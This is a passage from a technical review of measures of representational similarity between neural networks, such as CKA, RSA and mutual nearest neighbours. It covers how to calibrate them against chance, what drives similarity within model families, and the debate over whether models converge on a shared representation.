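This chance score is 0.80 with 4,096 units and 1,000 prompts, but 0.04 with 100,000 prompts. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual bias is usually smaller, but it still makes wide models look more alike than narrow ones. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score is only k/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

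Depth also biases the score when a researcher reports the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from, so they get a higher score even if nothing matches.

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases with a permutation test. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that each prompt in one model is paired with a random prompt in the other, and recompute the score, typically 200 times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

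s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

An observed CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25 when τ is 0.80. If the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle must also use its own best pair, or part of the bias remains.

This test shuffles prompts, not model labels, so it shows only that two models have something in common, not whether family or training data explains the similarity. It also assumes that the prompts are interchangeable, so related prompts, such as several questions about the same passage, again need restricted shuffling.

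The bias might help explain a strange result in *Convergence Without Understanding*, where models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The paper attributes the high score to shared architecture, which is plausible because even an untrained network preserves some of the structure of its input. This doesn't conflict with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that trained image networks are much less similar to untrained ones than to each other, because comparing untrained networks with each other is a different test. But a raw CKA score can't show the effect of training without a baseline from untrained models or shuffled prompts.

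Gröger and colleagues note that measures with different blind spots can lead to different conclusions, citing a 2021 evaluation by Frances Ding and colleagues and more recent work by Max Klabunde and colleagues. Reporting two or three measures is therefore safer than reporting one, provided that their blind spots differ. Agreement between CKA and RSA is weaker support than agreement between CKA and mutual nearest neighbours, because CKA and RSA both depend on the overall arrangement of the prompts.

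### What the measures show about family and data

Most of the evidence on what causes representational similarity comes from released models, but Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small models with the same architecture and varied how much their training sets overlapped. The models included image classifiers and language models trained on texts such as Shakespeare's works or simple stories. In nearly all cases, CKA rose with the share of training examples the two models had in common, both on data similar to the training data and on new kinds of data.

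The next experiment kept the data fixed and varied the task. Every image in a new dataset showed a coloured shape and a digit, and two classifiers learned from the same images with labels that overlapped to different degrees. With no overlap, one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. With partial overlap, each named two attributes, only one of which was the same for both. With full overlap, both named the shape, digit and colour. The more the labels overlapped, the more similar the networks became. Models can therefore develop different representations of identical inputs if their training requires different answers.

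To compare the factors, the researchers calculated mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reveals about another, between overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap, and 0.747 when both varied together. This ranking is weak evidence, partly because the task experiment used only one type of network, one dataset and three levels of overlap, while the data experiment covered several of each. In addition, mutual information measures how predictable the relationship is, not how much CKA changes. Both models in each pair had the same architecture, so the experiments can't be used to compare the effects of data and family.

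The measured effect of training data can also depend on which layers are compared. Kornblith and colleagues trained image networks on two different datasets and found that the early layers became similar but the later layers didn't. A researcher who compared only the early layers might conclude that the training data makes little difference.

#### Text encoders

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to compare 19 text encoders. Most were closest to members of their own family. But the three most similar models, BGE-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large, came from different families. They had scores of 0.98 to 0.99 with each other, while BGE-large scored only about 0.85 with the two smaller BGE models. Some models in the BGE and GTE families were also closest to the model of the same size in the other family. The paper doesn't test why, but shared starting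 weights, similar training data or equal width could all contribute.

The researchers also checked whether similar encoders find the same passages in a search. Cohere's encoder and E5-large had a CKA of 0.93, higher than the CKA between E5-large and the smaller E5 models. On a collection of medical texts, however, the two encoders shared only about five of their ten best results per query on average. Overlap was generally lower in larger collections. Encoders with a high CKA can return different results because CKA describes the arrangement of all the passages, while a search depends on the few closest to the query.

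Maps of language models look much the same with different encoders, even though the encoders disagree about individual passages. This is probably because a distance between two language models averages over hundreds or thousands of answers, so those disagreements tend to cancel out.

#### Release date and family

In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) wanted to know both how similar models are and why. They gave 43 language models from ten families about 7,700 artificial sentences, which differed in 12 known features, such as the type of relative clause or the frequency of a word. For each layer, they fitted a formula that predicts the distance between two sentences' activations from the differences in their features. They then measured how much the prediction worsened when they shuffled one feature at a time. The resulting list of 12 or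 more importance values is the layer's "linguistic signature".

Models have different numbers of layers, so the researchers used an alignment method that can stretch or compress one model's sequence of signatures to match another's. They then fitted a similar formula to the distances between models, using the models' properties as features. Release date was the best predictor of similarity, followed by family. Number of weights, amount of training data and depth mattered less, and architecture class (Transformer, state-space or recurrent) added little.

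Architecture had only a weak influence, as one comparison shows. For a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, the closest signature from another family came from a much smaller Mamba model, which isn't a Transformer. The farthest came from Qwen3-4B, which is a Transformer like Pythia and closer to it in size. Pythia and this version of Mamba were both trained on the Pile, so shared pretraining data is a likely explanation, though the study doesn't test it.

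The result has the same weakness as other comparisons of public models. Jalouzot and colleagues acknowledge that release date stands in for many changes that happened together, including changes in training data, training methods and architectural details. Members of a family also tend to be released at about the same time, which makes the two leading factors, family and release date, hard to separate. Only three of the ten families are not Transformers. All the sentences test a narrow part of grammar, so the signatures might group the models differently on questions about ethics or medicine.

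Ordinary RSA on the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models also showed that members of a family change in similar ways from layer to layer, so the family pattern doesn't depend on the new method.

#### Shared geometry within families

Models in the same family already resemble one another in their token embeddings, before any further processing. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* found that the angles between token embeddings are often similar across a family, even when the vectors have different lengths. The similarity is close enough that a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, can be transferred from one model in the family to another.

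This is more convincing than a high similarity score alone because it shows that the shared geometry affects behaviour, but it doesn't identify which of the family members' shared characteristics is the cause.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training data influences how models cluster concepts. In three of four models, concepts that often occur together formed clear clusters, but true synonyms with different wording did so only in Mistral. Models that had learned meanings independently of their training text should have grouped the synonyms as well. Four models are too few to show how much architecture contributes.

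### Are all models converging?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, regardless of architecture and even if some train on text and others on images. If they are right, differences between model families should shrink as models improve.

The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Vision models received the images, language models received the captions, and each pair of vision and language models was given a mutual nearest-neighbour score with k set to 10. Better language models had higher scores with the vision models, although neither kind had trained on the other's data.

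Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of vision and language models and corrected for width and depth. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they report no systematic increase with size after it. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

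Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may include anything with wheels, because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions of images, a vision model can find cars in the same pose and a language model can find captions about the same make of car, so the two models' neighbours differ even though both sets are good matches.

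They tested this by enlarging the collection:

| Collection | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.008 | 0.001 |

A larger collection makes the test stricter for any fixed k, so some decline is expected. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. The score for text and images was also stable when k grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1%. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so Gröger and colleagues found neighbour agreement at this same coarse level.

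Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models didn't continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported, though it partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

According to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, much of the dispute comes from different standards. Convergence to one common representation is a strong claim. Overlap between lists of neighbours is one of the weakest forms of agreement, because identical geometry guarantees it but models with very different geometries can also show it. This explains why the researchers could reach different conclusions from similar data. The original evidence still supports only broad agreement between text and images.

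*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that symmetric measures can't show whether one model is moving towards another or both are moving. Using a measure that gives different scores in each direction, it found that 58 models of three kinds converge towards language. The paper's explanation for this is an unproven interpretation.

The dispute is mostly about text and images, so it doesn't settle whether language-model families are converging. A more relevant result comes from Koepke and colleagues, who used RSA to compare how six language models from different families ordered detailed captions of photographs within each category. The scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, so by this measure, language models from different developers represent the same text in almost the same way.

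High RSA scores between families are consistent with the family clusters on maps of answers. Any competent language model has to represent two captions about red sports cars as similar, and this shared knowledge pushes every RSA score towards 1. The differences between families are in the small remainder, much as in the log-likelihood maps, where double centring removes what all models have in common. A study of family effects should therefore test whether scores are higher within families than between them, even if all are above 0.9.

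### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| Which models give similar answers? | Vectors built from outputs |
| Did fine-tuning move models with the same base in the same direction? | Delta Activations |
| Do models from different developers organise the same prompts in a similar way? | Calibrated CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance |
| Which layer in one model corresponds to a given layer in another? | Linear CKA |
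| Do two models agree on which prompts are most alike? | Mutual nearest neighbours, for several values of k |
| Do two layers contain the same information, however strongly each represents it? | CCA, with many more prompts than hidden units |
| Which features of a text make two models similar? | Linguistic signatures |

A researcher who wants to know whether family or fine-tuning data influences behaviour more should start with the outputs, because similar activations, by any of these measures, don't guarantee similar behaviour. The measures are more useful for finding where an effect arises. In the experiment with two base models and two datasets, a researcher could compute CKA at every layer between models that share a base but not a dataset, and compare it with the CKA between different seeds of the same base and dataset. The data begin to change how the model arranges the prompts at the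 first layer where the CKA between datasets falls clearly below the CKA between seeds. CKA ignores any shift that is the same for all prompts, so the researcher should also measure the average difference in activations at each layer.
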